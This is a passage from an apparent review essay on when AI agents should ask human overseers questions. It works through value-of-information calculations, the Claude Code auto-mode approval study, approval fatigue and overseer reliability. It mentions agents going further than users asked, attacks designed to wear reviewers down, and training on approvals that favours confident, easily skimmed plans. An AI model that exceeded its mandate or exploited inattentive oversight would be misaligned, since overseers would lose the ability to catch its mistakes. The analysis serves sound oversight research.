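4. The agent adds an imagined reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and finds the action that is now best. It does this for every reply.
5. It averages the expected payoffs of those actions, then subtracts the expected payoff of acting now and the query cost.
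6. If the best question has a result above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

The new probabilities in step 4 don't have to average out to the old ones, so the proof that free information cannot hurt doesn't strictly apply to this agent.

The researchers tested it in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. Two were the guessing games about animals and diseases, where a correct animal earned a reward of 1 and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and recommended one of three new flights. The fourth was an online shop, where the researchers had deleted details from the shopping requests. They compared the agent with four others. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one was told to ask when it thought it needed to, and one asked until the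 model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

The table gives the net payoffs for GPT-4.1 at two query costs. The game scores combine ten rounds of animals with one diagnosis. For the fixed number and the threshold, each column uses the best setting the researchers tried.

| Strategy | Games, cost 0.01 | Games, cost 0.05 | Flights, 0.01 | Flights, 0.05 | Shop, 0.01 | Shop, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
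| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ask when the model sees a need | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The value rule did best in three columns and tied for best in a fourth. Its main advantage is that nobody had to tune it. In the games, the best fixed number of questions was 20 at the lower penalty per question and 10 at the higher one. An agent that still asked 20 at the higher penalty scored only 6.00. In the shop, where a question added little, never asking did best once the penalty reached 0.05.

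In one pair of games, using the same confidence threshold led an agent to ask too many questions in one game and too few in the other. With the threshold at 90%, the agent asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information agent stopped after eight, at 55% confidence, because its best guess was already the alpaca and another question would not have helped enough to justify asking it. In the medical game, the threshold agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. With ten times as much at stake, the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation. These two dialogues were hand-picked, but the same pattern follows from the arithmetic for the folder.

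With Gemini, the value rule beat the best alternative by 0.34 to 1.36 points when the penalty for asking was 0.05 or less. At 0.10 it trailed a tuned threshold by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it stands to gain on average, so this loss suggests that Gemini's estimates of the answers' value were too high. The paper's detailed results for the same model and games give lower scores, such as 7.38 instead of 8.64 at a penalty of 0.01, so margins of a few tenths of a point mean little.

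### Acting first and being corrected

Dong and colleagues assume that the interaction ends when the agent acts. REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, can also allow for a user who corrects it. For ambiguous questions, it keeps up to five hypotheses about what the user means and uses the language model's scores for them, scaled to add up to one, as probabilities. REVOIR then estimates a separate value for asking and for acting. The value of asking is the expected payoff after a simulated reply, minus the costs of the question and the reply. The value of acting is

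$$\text{payoff now} + P(\text{correction}) \times (\text{payoff after correction} - \text{cost of correction}).$$

REVOIR calculates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, and it asks only if asking has a higher value than not asking.

Take the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Say the assistant is 70% sure that the user means the older film, a right answer is worth 10, and a question or a correction costs 2. Asking first is worth 8. Answering "Edmund Gwenn", the actor in the 1947 film, is worth

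$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (10 - 2) = 9.4,$$

because the user has to step in only 30% of the time. If the first answer were final, it would be worth 7 and the assistant should ask. All this depends on the user noticing a mistake. Someone who doesn't know who played Santa can't tell that the name belongs to the wrong film unless the answer mentions the year.

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with several possible meanings each. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The competitors included a version of REVOIR that maximized information gain minus costs, a version that asked until its entropy fell below a tuned threshold, and a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, meaning that it had extra training for this purpose. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the most accurate setting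 of each method gave these results:

| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions and corrections (user can correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.3 | 0.451 | 4.3 | 0.507 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR and the information-gain version have close scores, with the information-gain version slightly ahead when the user can correct mistakes, but they differ in how much work they require from the user. When corrections became possible, only REVOIR reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. The other methods asked at least as many questions as before and received corrections as well. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain and entropy versions again scored close to REVOIR when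 the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Some of that gap may come from the test's design. The researchers rescaled entropy to run from 0 to 1 so they could compare it with query costs, and a different scale would have changed how many questions the information-gain version asked. But when both versions asked about two questions, REVOIR still scored higher, 0.537 to 0.526. This is probably because the information-gain version asks questions to identify exactly what the user meant, even when one answer would suit several meanings.

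The fine-tuned model did worse than a policy of never asking when its first answer was final. The researchers suspect its training favoured questions that made the reference answer easier to predict, and such questions may do little to help the model write a good answer of its own.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a capable model can work out for itself when to ask a question. They used ReAct, a standard method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers think the models spend the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether they have understood the question.

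Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered a film trivia question without asking which version the user meant, by listing the actors from the 1947 film, the remake and the television versions. With answers like this, it beat every method that asked questions. The grading did not penalize length, so covering every meaning did not lower the score. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder can't cover both options and has to choose one.

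The household test, ADAPT, shows how much an agent's performance depends on its hypotheses about the user. The agent prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR's 56–59% satisfaction rate came from the version that had seen sample users and tracked the probability of each preference separately. Without the sample users, that version satisfied 50–52% of preferences with about two questions, roughly the same share as an agent that always asked and needed 22. A version that tracked whole preference profiles satisfied only 33–36%, no better than an ordinary prompted model. Both versions used the same rule for asking, so the difference came from their beliefs about the user.

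### Tests with simulated users

REVOIR predicts replies with its own model of the user, and that model can be wrong. In one test, the simulated user brushed off one question in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's user model did not account for. REVOIR still had the highest score on both Llama models when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, REVOIR had the highest score on the larger model, and on the smaller one it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version's score while asking about half as many questions. The pattern held for the smaller model as the share of dismissive replies rose to 90%, while the ReAct agents got visibly worse. Dismissive replies only withhold information, and the test did not include users who answered confidently and wrongly.

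Nine people checked the simulated user's judgments by reading logged conversations and deciding whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. Of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted 10, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often an assistant needs correcting. In the grid and highway experiments, the operator was a computer program, and Dong and colleagues assigned a fixed penalty to each question rather than measuring effort. The evidence that the value rule saves people trouble is therefore indirect.

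### How people decide when to ask

People face the same choice when someone gives them a vague instruction. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's decision to ask a question depends on both how uncertain they are and how bad a mistake would be. Its hypothesis was that asking increases with expected regret, which is how much worse a person does on average by choosing the best action now than by choosing once they know the facts. Expected regret equals the expected value of perfect information.

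In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had four drinks or eight. Customers were either equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks, or almost certain to want one of the two. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer was after. When the list was long, they asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When it was short, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but made them more likely to list everything.

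The researchers' model explains why. It sets the payoff of a short, relevant answer at 1, an irrelevant one at 0, and a full list at 1 minus the effort of giving it. Fitting the model to the responses gave an effort of about 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. With the long list, the expected regret is 0.32 for an unsure bartender and 0.17 for a fairly confident one. With the short list, it is 0.11 for both, because reciting all four drinks is the best option either way. The model predicted well how often people asked questions, and versions that left out either uncertainty or effort fitted the responses worse.

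The second experiment is less favourable to the value rule. In it, 120 participants rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A mistake could be minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and more uncertainty did not raise it further. Making the consequences serious raised the rating by only 4.5 points.

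Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the jump as a threshold on expected regret that both levels of uncertainty exceeded. But uncertainty raised the ratings almost as much when mistakes were minor (19 points) as when they were serious (21 points). Opening a second cabinet takes about as long as asking which one has the pots, so people following a strict value rule would ask much less in the minor cases. Participants seem to have asked mainly because they were unsure and adjusted only slightly for the stakes. They were rating imaginary situations in which asking had no downside for them, which may have made it look more attractive than it is at work.

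People may also ask more than the payoffs justify when questions do cost something. In *Ask or Tell*, participants taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks and could either test what the student knew or give instructions. They asked more when they were more uncertain, which is often consistent with a value-of-information rule, but they favoured questions even when this cost them money.

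Human questions are therefore an imperfect standard for an AI agent to copy. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) found a further difficulty in a collaborative dialogue task, where a model's uncertainty did not match the points at which people asked for clarification. A model that learns to ask where people ask may fail to ask about things that are obvious to people but not to the model.

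## What a question costs and what a fallible answer is worth

In the calculations for the folder, asking lowered the payoff by 2 and the overseer always answered correctly. Real overseers lose more time to a question than they spend answering it, and they sometimes approve things they don't want. Both make asking less attractive than it was in those calculations.

### What goes into the query cost

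The cost of 2 stood for two minutes of reading and answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) also counts the cost of notifying the human and of each period in which the task stays unfinished. If the overseer needs another three minutes to resume their work, the query cost rises to 5, and the range in which the agent should ask shrinks from 0.2–0.98 to 0.5–0.95. If the agent puts ten folders into one message, the interruption adds only 0.3 to the cost of each, and the range is almost as wide as it was at a cost of 2.

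The timing of an interruption matters too. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either mid-task or at a natural break. Those interrupted mid-task took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious.

The harm from a delay depends on what else the agent can do while it waits. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records for it, do work that doesn't require it, or ask a human. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the human can reply in the meantime. If the agent finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question, and the human has only been interrupted. When several agents share one human, each question also delays the others, so no rule that considers each agent separately is optimal.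 In simulations, coordinating the agents cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

Some questions also take more effort than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores this effort by giving each question 1 point, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if the agent could have avoided it, for instance by looking up the answer. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with this score 75% of the time about which one took more effort. The paper also tests eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers, limiting them to between one and three questions per task. The limits reduced the effort score by 36–73%, and the models kept 86–94% of the reward they earned without a limit.

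An agent that follows the value rule should leave out the penalty for avoidable questions, because the low value of their answers already counts against asking them. The researchers also tested a filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' rule, but it didn't save any attention. Attention use was 30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 for agents that could ask freely. The filter may have done poorly because it scored questions by information gain, regardless of whether the answer would change the agent's action.

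### An overseer who approves almost everything

At $p = 0.95$, a perfect answer is worth 5.0, because there is a 5% chance that it prevents a loss of 100. Now suppose the overseer approves every deletion they want but stops only 13.6% of those they don't want. The answer is then worth

$$0.05 \times 0.136 \times 100 = 0.68,$$

which is less than the query cost of 2. The agent should delete the folder without asking. An approval from this overseer is weak evidence, since it raises $p$ only from 0.95 to 0.957.

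At $p = 0.95$, asking is worthwhile only if the overseer stops more than 40% of unwanted deletions. If the overseer stops 13.6%, asking about this folder isn't worthwhile at any value of $p$, because the answer is worth only about 1.2 even at the break-even point, where it is worth most.

A question can remain worthless even when the stakes are higher. For the folder that may hold irreplaceable records, a wrong deletion loses 1,000 and the agent should delete only if $p$ is above 0.99. At $p = 0.95$ it would leave the folder, and it should still do so if an approval raises $p$ to 0.957, so the answer is worth nothing. An agent that treated the approval as conclusive would delete the folder, at an expected loss of 33.7.

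### How often people stop a dangerous command

The figure of 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that, by default, used to ask for the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals for users on its individual and team plans, and published a study to support the change.

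Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped just 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%, so a human reviewer behind the check would have added very little. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this decline comes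 from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tire.

Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Attackers may learn to exploit it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed specifically to wear reviewers down.

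In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the rejections are still good evidence that users don't approve everything they are shown.

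The study has two main limitations. First, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destroyed file, and a developer protecting months of work might check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Second, Anthropic makes the product and had an interest in showing that users could do without the prompts. Anthropic also reports data from real use that support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

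Independent research also finds that people approve actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The approval prompts may be part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

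People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The results imply that participants who had to approve every action blocked roughly 60% of those 7. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep them alert. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to one kind of prompt in one setting, and overseers can be far more reliable.

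The table applies these rates to the folder at $p = 0.95$, assuming that the overseer approves every deletion they want.

| Overseer | Unwanted actions stopped | Value of the answer | Value minus query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Like Yan's participants | about 60% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Like Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | −1.15 |
| Like the same study's testers overall | 13.6% | 0.68 | −1.32 |
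| Like its testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | −1.75 |

At 89%, the automated check would be worth 4.45 and take none of the overseer's time. But the commands in the study were obviously dangerous, whereas an old folder may show no sign that its owner wants to keep it. An earlier test supports this concern. Anthropic ran a version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, which is the question a query is meant to answer.

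### When each question makes the next answer worse

If overseers become less careful with every prompt, each question lowers the value of later answers, and the query cost should include this loss. Suppose one extra question lowers the share of unwanted deletions the overseer stops by half a percentage point for each of the next 50 questions. If all 50 questions concern folders at $p = 0.95$, each answer loses 0.025 in value, for a total loss of 1.25. This raises the query cost from 2 to 3.25.

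*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that either classifies an image itself or passes it to a human, taking into account how many images the human has already handled. It learned its policy from simulated people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. On all four image collections tested, it did better than methods that treat human accuracy as constant. The test also used simulated people with the same general pattern of fatigue, which gave FALCON an advantage it might not have with real people.

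Another approach is to track how often the human has been right lately. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns the usual pattern of such changes and adjusts to the human's recent record. On an image-labelling task, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that assumed fixed reliability. The human in this test was simulated to follow the accuracy of three real annotators, and the gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers.

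With this approach, the system finds out whether the human was right only on the cases it passes on, and an agent on the shared drive would have the same problem. If it stops asking a tired overseer, it cannot tell when the overseer has recovered, so it has to ask an occasional question to check. An agent that misjudges the overseer's reliability will also misjudge the value of asking.

### Restoring the overseer's attention

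In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object to treating an overseer's inattention as a given. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who spend their days approving an agent's actions lose the attention and skills they need to catch its mistakes. They think developers should treat this as a design fault and correct it.

Overseers could record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, and agents could present related actions together for review. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss one a break or a different task. They could also rotate reviewers and make sure that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving.

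Many of these measures would raise the query cost as well as the overseer's reliability. If extra care doubled the cost of a question about the folder from 2 to 4, the overseer would have to stop more than 80% of unwanted deletions for asking to be worthwhile at $p = 0.95$. That seems achievable for a few questions a day, but much less so for the dozens or hundreds of prompts that a coding agent can generate. The proposals therefore work best with a rule that limits the number of questions.

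Mitchell and colleagues base the case for their proposals on research into automation and human attention, and did not test the proposals on people overseeing AI agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

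Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which narrows the disagreement. Its study is good evidence that frequent permission prompts, as currently designed, don't produce careful review. The study didn't test redesigned prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the proposals would work.

### What the overseer would click and what they would conclude

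An agent that predicts what the overseer would say if asked could be predicting what they would click now, in the middle of other work, or what they would say after opening the folder and thinking about it. The agent can learn what the overseer wants only from the considered answer, and $p$ has so far been the probability that this answer is "delete it".

If $p$ is the probability that the overseer wants a folder deleted, and the overseer stops 13.6% of unwanted deletions, the probability of an approving click is $p + 0.864(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.5, this is about 0.93, which is above the break-even point of 0.91. An agent that mistakes the predicted click for the overseer's wish therefore deletes the folder, expecting to earn about 2.5, but its true expected payoff is −45. An agent that predicts the overseer's considered answer leaves the folder alone or asks for a careful look. The agent that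 relies on clicks would delete every folder with $p$ above about 0.33, including many that the overseer probably wants to keep.

Developers can easily make this mistake, because software logs record clicks and seldom record what people would have decided with more time. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop if companies train their models using approvals as evidence of success. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training would produce more such summaries and plans, and careful review would become even rarer.

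The distinction also affects which question to ask. At $p = 0.85$, asking the same overseer for a quick click has no value, because an approval raises $p$ only to 0.87 and the agent would still leave the folder alone. A question that gets the overseer to open the folder and answer correctly is worth 8.5. Even at a cost of 4, it has a net value of 4.5, whereas the quick question at a cost of 2 has a net value of −2.

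*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) showed how to calculate the value of asking a question while distinguishing the true answer from the human's response. One version of the paper's system applies the value-of-information rule with three models. The first estimates the true answer from the case alone, the second predicts the human's response, and the third estimates the true answer after the human responds. For the folder at $p = 0.95$, the second model predicts an approval 99.3% of the time, and the third raises $p$ to 0.957 after an approval and lowers it to 0 after a refusal. The value of the answer is again 0.68.

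In one test, Wilder and colleagues used 127 images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A pathologist with unlimited time had supplied the correct diagnosis for each image, and a panel working under realistic time pressure had provided the human responses. The system could therefore learn how far to trust a hurried answer in different kinds of cases. More than 68% of the panel's errors were in a group containing only 10% of the images. When the models and the rule for asking were trained together, the system's error rate in that group fell from 29% to zero. It made more errors on images where the panel was almost always right, but overall losses still fell by 2%.

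To use this method on the shared drive, a developer would need careful answers about at least some folders. Without them, the agent could learn to predict the overseer's clicks but couldn't learn how often those clicks are mistaken.

### When the overseer decides whether to look

An overseer who approves without looking may be making a sensible choice. Suppose that checking a folder takes two minutes, that a wrong deletion loses 100 minutes of work, and that one in a hundred of the agent's proposed deletions is wrong. Checking then saves an average of one minute of work per folder, so the overseer does better to approve without checking. If the agent asks only about folders where the chance of a mistake is one in twenty, checking saves an average of five minutes and is worth the time. So the overseer's reliability depends partly on what else the agent asks about.

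*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models the AI's choice to go ahead or ask together with the human's choice to trust it or step in. In a contextual bandit, each round presents a new decision whose physical effects don't carry over to the next.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf and detects that the shelf's bracket is damaged, which the operator cannot see. Going ahead loses 840 on average if the bracket is damaged and gains 430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30%, so going ahead looks worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$. Stepping in loses nothing, but the operator would do it only if they put the chance of damage above 34%. If the operator infers nothing from being asked, they will let the robot go ahead. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that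 predicts this response goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably topple.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The operator then learns of the danger from the question, and will stop the robot if they care about the damage. Some operators would rather have the speed, so the robot doesn't know whether this one cares. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that they care is above $100/840$, or about 0.12. The operator's initial estimate of 30% no longer matters. If the probability that they care is 0.5, the two together gain an average of 96 per decision compared with never asking.

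The robot knows something the human doesn't, which is the reverse of the folder example. Most permission prompts combine the two, because the agent knows more about what a command does and the overseer knows more about what they want. The value of asking then includes what the overseer learns from the question, which the rule for the folder omits.

Tong suggests that designers make questions credible, or scarce enough to be informative. Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that scarcity is enough. Some participants wrote standing rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions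 that went through. However, the rules selected prompts by category, so a prompt didn't indicate that the agent was uncertain about that particular action. The experiment did not include an agent that asks only when it is uncertain and explains why, which would give the overseer a better reason to look.

A question that the operator ignores can still be worth asking if it changes how they respond to later questions. Tong analyzes an operator who takes a question into account only from the following round. If the robot values each round at 90% of the one before, asking every time it knows of damage is better than never asking when the probability that the operator cares is above 0.13. That threshold is only slightly higher than the 0.12 for an operator who responds at once.

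## One question at a time and the long-run value of asking

An agent that follows the value-of-information rule compares acting now with asking one question and then acting. But it can often ask again after hearing the reply, and the reply may also help with later decisions. Decision theorists call a rule myopic if it values the next query as if it were the last. Myopic rules are popular because planning a series of questions usually takes too much computation, but they can lead an agent to act when it should ask.

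### Planning over future beliefs

To plan a series of questions, the agent has to consider everything it might come to believe. Let $W(b)$ be the best expected payoff, after query costs, for an agent with beliefs $b$ that may ask as many questions as it likes. As before, $V(b)$ is the expected payoff of the best immediate action. Then

$$W(b) = \max\Big\{V(b),\; \max_q \Big[\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, W(b_y) - c\Big]\Big\}.$$

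If $V(b)$ is the larger term, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks the best question, updates its beliefs to $b_y$ and faces the same choice again. The myopic rule replaces $W(b_y)$ with $V(b_y)$, which amounts to assuming that the agent will act right after the reply.

Computing $W$ for one set of beliefs requires computing it for every set of beliefs that could follow, and their number grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no questions allow nearly a million possible sequences of five questions and replies. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) gives efficient algorithms for evidence that forms a chain, such as successive readings from one sensor, but proves that slightly more general problems are intractable. The value of evidence for a decision is hard to compute even if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is known. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026)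 states a similar equation for a program deciding whether to keep computing, and describes it as an ideal that a program could not solve efficiently. Because of this difficulty, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues looks only one step ahead.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), the version of the value rule that Cohn and colleagues compared with Active Sampling, is myopic about questions but not about actions. Let $M$ be a complete description of the agent's environment and of what the operator values, and let $V_M(\pi)$ be the long-term payoff of following plan $\pi$ if $M$ is true. The plan that looks best under beliefs $b$ is $\pi_b$. The gain from asking $q$ and hearing $y$ is

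$$\text{Gain}(q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b_y}\big[V_M(\pi_{b_y}) - V_M(\pi_b)\big].$$

The agent asks the best question if that question's average gain exceeds the query cost. The formula judges the old plan by the updated beliefs, because otherwise a reply with bad news would count as a loss even when it helped the agent find a better route.

Cohn and colleagues proved that EMG picks the best question when the agent can ask only one and never changes its plan again after the reply. They tested it on two problems small enough to check every possible question. In the "tree", the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four places. In the "grid", it crosses nine squares to reach a goal, and some squares carry penalties. The agent could ask either where an action was likely to lead or what reward a place gave. The table shows how much the answers improved the agent's payoff on average.

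| Problem and type of question | One random question | One EMG question | Best single question in hindsight | Two EMG questions | Best fixed pair in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, where actions lead | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Grid, where actions lead | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 2.31 | 2.13 |

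Asking two questions breaks the first condition, but EMG still did about as well as the best fixed pair of questions. Sometimes it did better, because the agent could choose its second question after seeing the first reply. This is encouraging, but a fixed pair is a fairly weak standard, since the best strategy would also adapt its second question and would choose the first with the second in mind. The researchers could not compute that strategy, even for problems this small.

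### Answers that only matter together

In a variant of the folder example, the overseer is away and the agent can only ask two colleagues who share the drive. Each colleague is right 80% of the time about what the overseer wants, and their mistakes are independent. The agent starts at $p = 0.5$.

If one colleague says "delete it", $p$ rises to 0.8. That is still below the break-even point of 0.91, so the agent leaves the folder, as it would have done anyway. A single opinion is therefore worth 0. But if both colleagues say "delete it", the odds rise to 16 to 1 and $p$ to 0.94, and the agent deletes the folder. Two opinions are worth

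$$0.5 \times 0.8^2 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.2^2 \times 100 = 3.2 - 2 = 1.2.$$

A myopic agent asks neither colleague, however little a question costs. Suppose each question costs 0.5. A better plan is to ask one colleague, and to ask the other only if the first says "delete it", which happens half the time. The average cost is 0.75, which leaves a net gain of 0.45. The plan stops being worthwhile once a question costs more than 0.8. At the usual query cost of 2, the myopic agent is right to ask nobody.

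More colleagues make the pattern clearer. These are the values before query costs:

| Colleagues asked | Value of their answers | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 0.61 |

The agent of Dong and colleagues applies the one-question rule again at every turn. This would not help, because the agent would never get the first opinion that makes the second one valuable.

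Hay, Russell et al. (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied the same problem for a program that can run simulations, each with a fixed penalty, before it chooses a move in a game such as Go. They proved that whenever another simulation is best under the myopic rule, it is also best under the full solution. So if paid answers are an agent's only source of information, a myopic agent can stop too early but never too late. They also showed that stopping is safe when the agent would stop under the myopic rule both now and after every series of replies it could still receive. The example with the colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because a myopic agent would stop at $p = 0.5$ but not after one reply of "delete it", when the second opinion is worth 2.4.

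Hay and colleagues also proved that the best strategy asks, on average, no more questions than the value of perfect information divided by the query cost. For this folder, at 0.5 a question, the limit is ten. A particular run can exceed it. If the agent has plenty of colleagues to ask and their answers keep cancelling out, $p$ keeps returning to 0.5, where the agent has as much reason to ask as it did at the start, however many questions it has already asked.

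### Why a little information can be worthless

Economists had noticed the same thing about information in general. Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under conditions that look mild, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the expected payoff. If larger amounts have value, that value must at some point grow faster than the amount of information, which makes it nonconcave. Most goods, by contrast, are worth less per unit the more one has. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, note that a buyer of such information will buy either none or a substantial amount.

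An agent with a fixed number of questions should therefore concentrate them on a few cases. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) analyzes how to divide measurements among several alternatives to find the best one. When many of the alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them equally. Similarly, if an agent has ten folders at $p = 0.5$ and can ask for ten opinions, one opinion on each folder is worth nothing in total, but three or four on each of three folders are worth about 7.1. The paper also shows that the value becomes concave once the agent has measured each alternative often enough.

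*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that the first step is worthless because a small amount of information usually moves beliefs too little to change which action is best. An agent at $p = 0.5$ is so far from the break-even point that a single colleague's opinion has value only if the colleague is right more than 91% of the time.

Chade and Schlee examine several exceptions to this result. One occurs when the decision maker is indifferent between two actions. At this break-even point, even a colleague who is right only 55% of the time gives an answer worth about 0.9, because any evidence is enough to decide between the actions. Another occurs when a source provides little information on average but sometimes settles the matter. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the absent overseer sees a message and answers it correctly. At $p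 = 0.5$ a definite answer is worth 5, so sending the message is worth 0.5, and halving that chance would halve the value.

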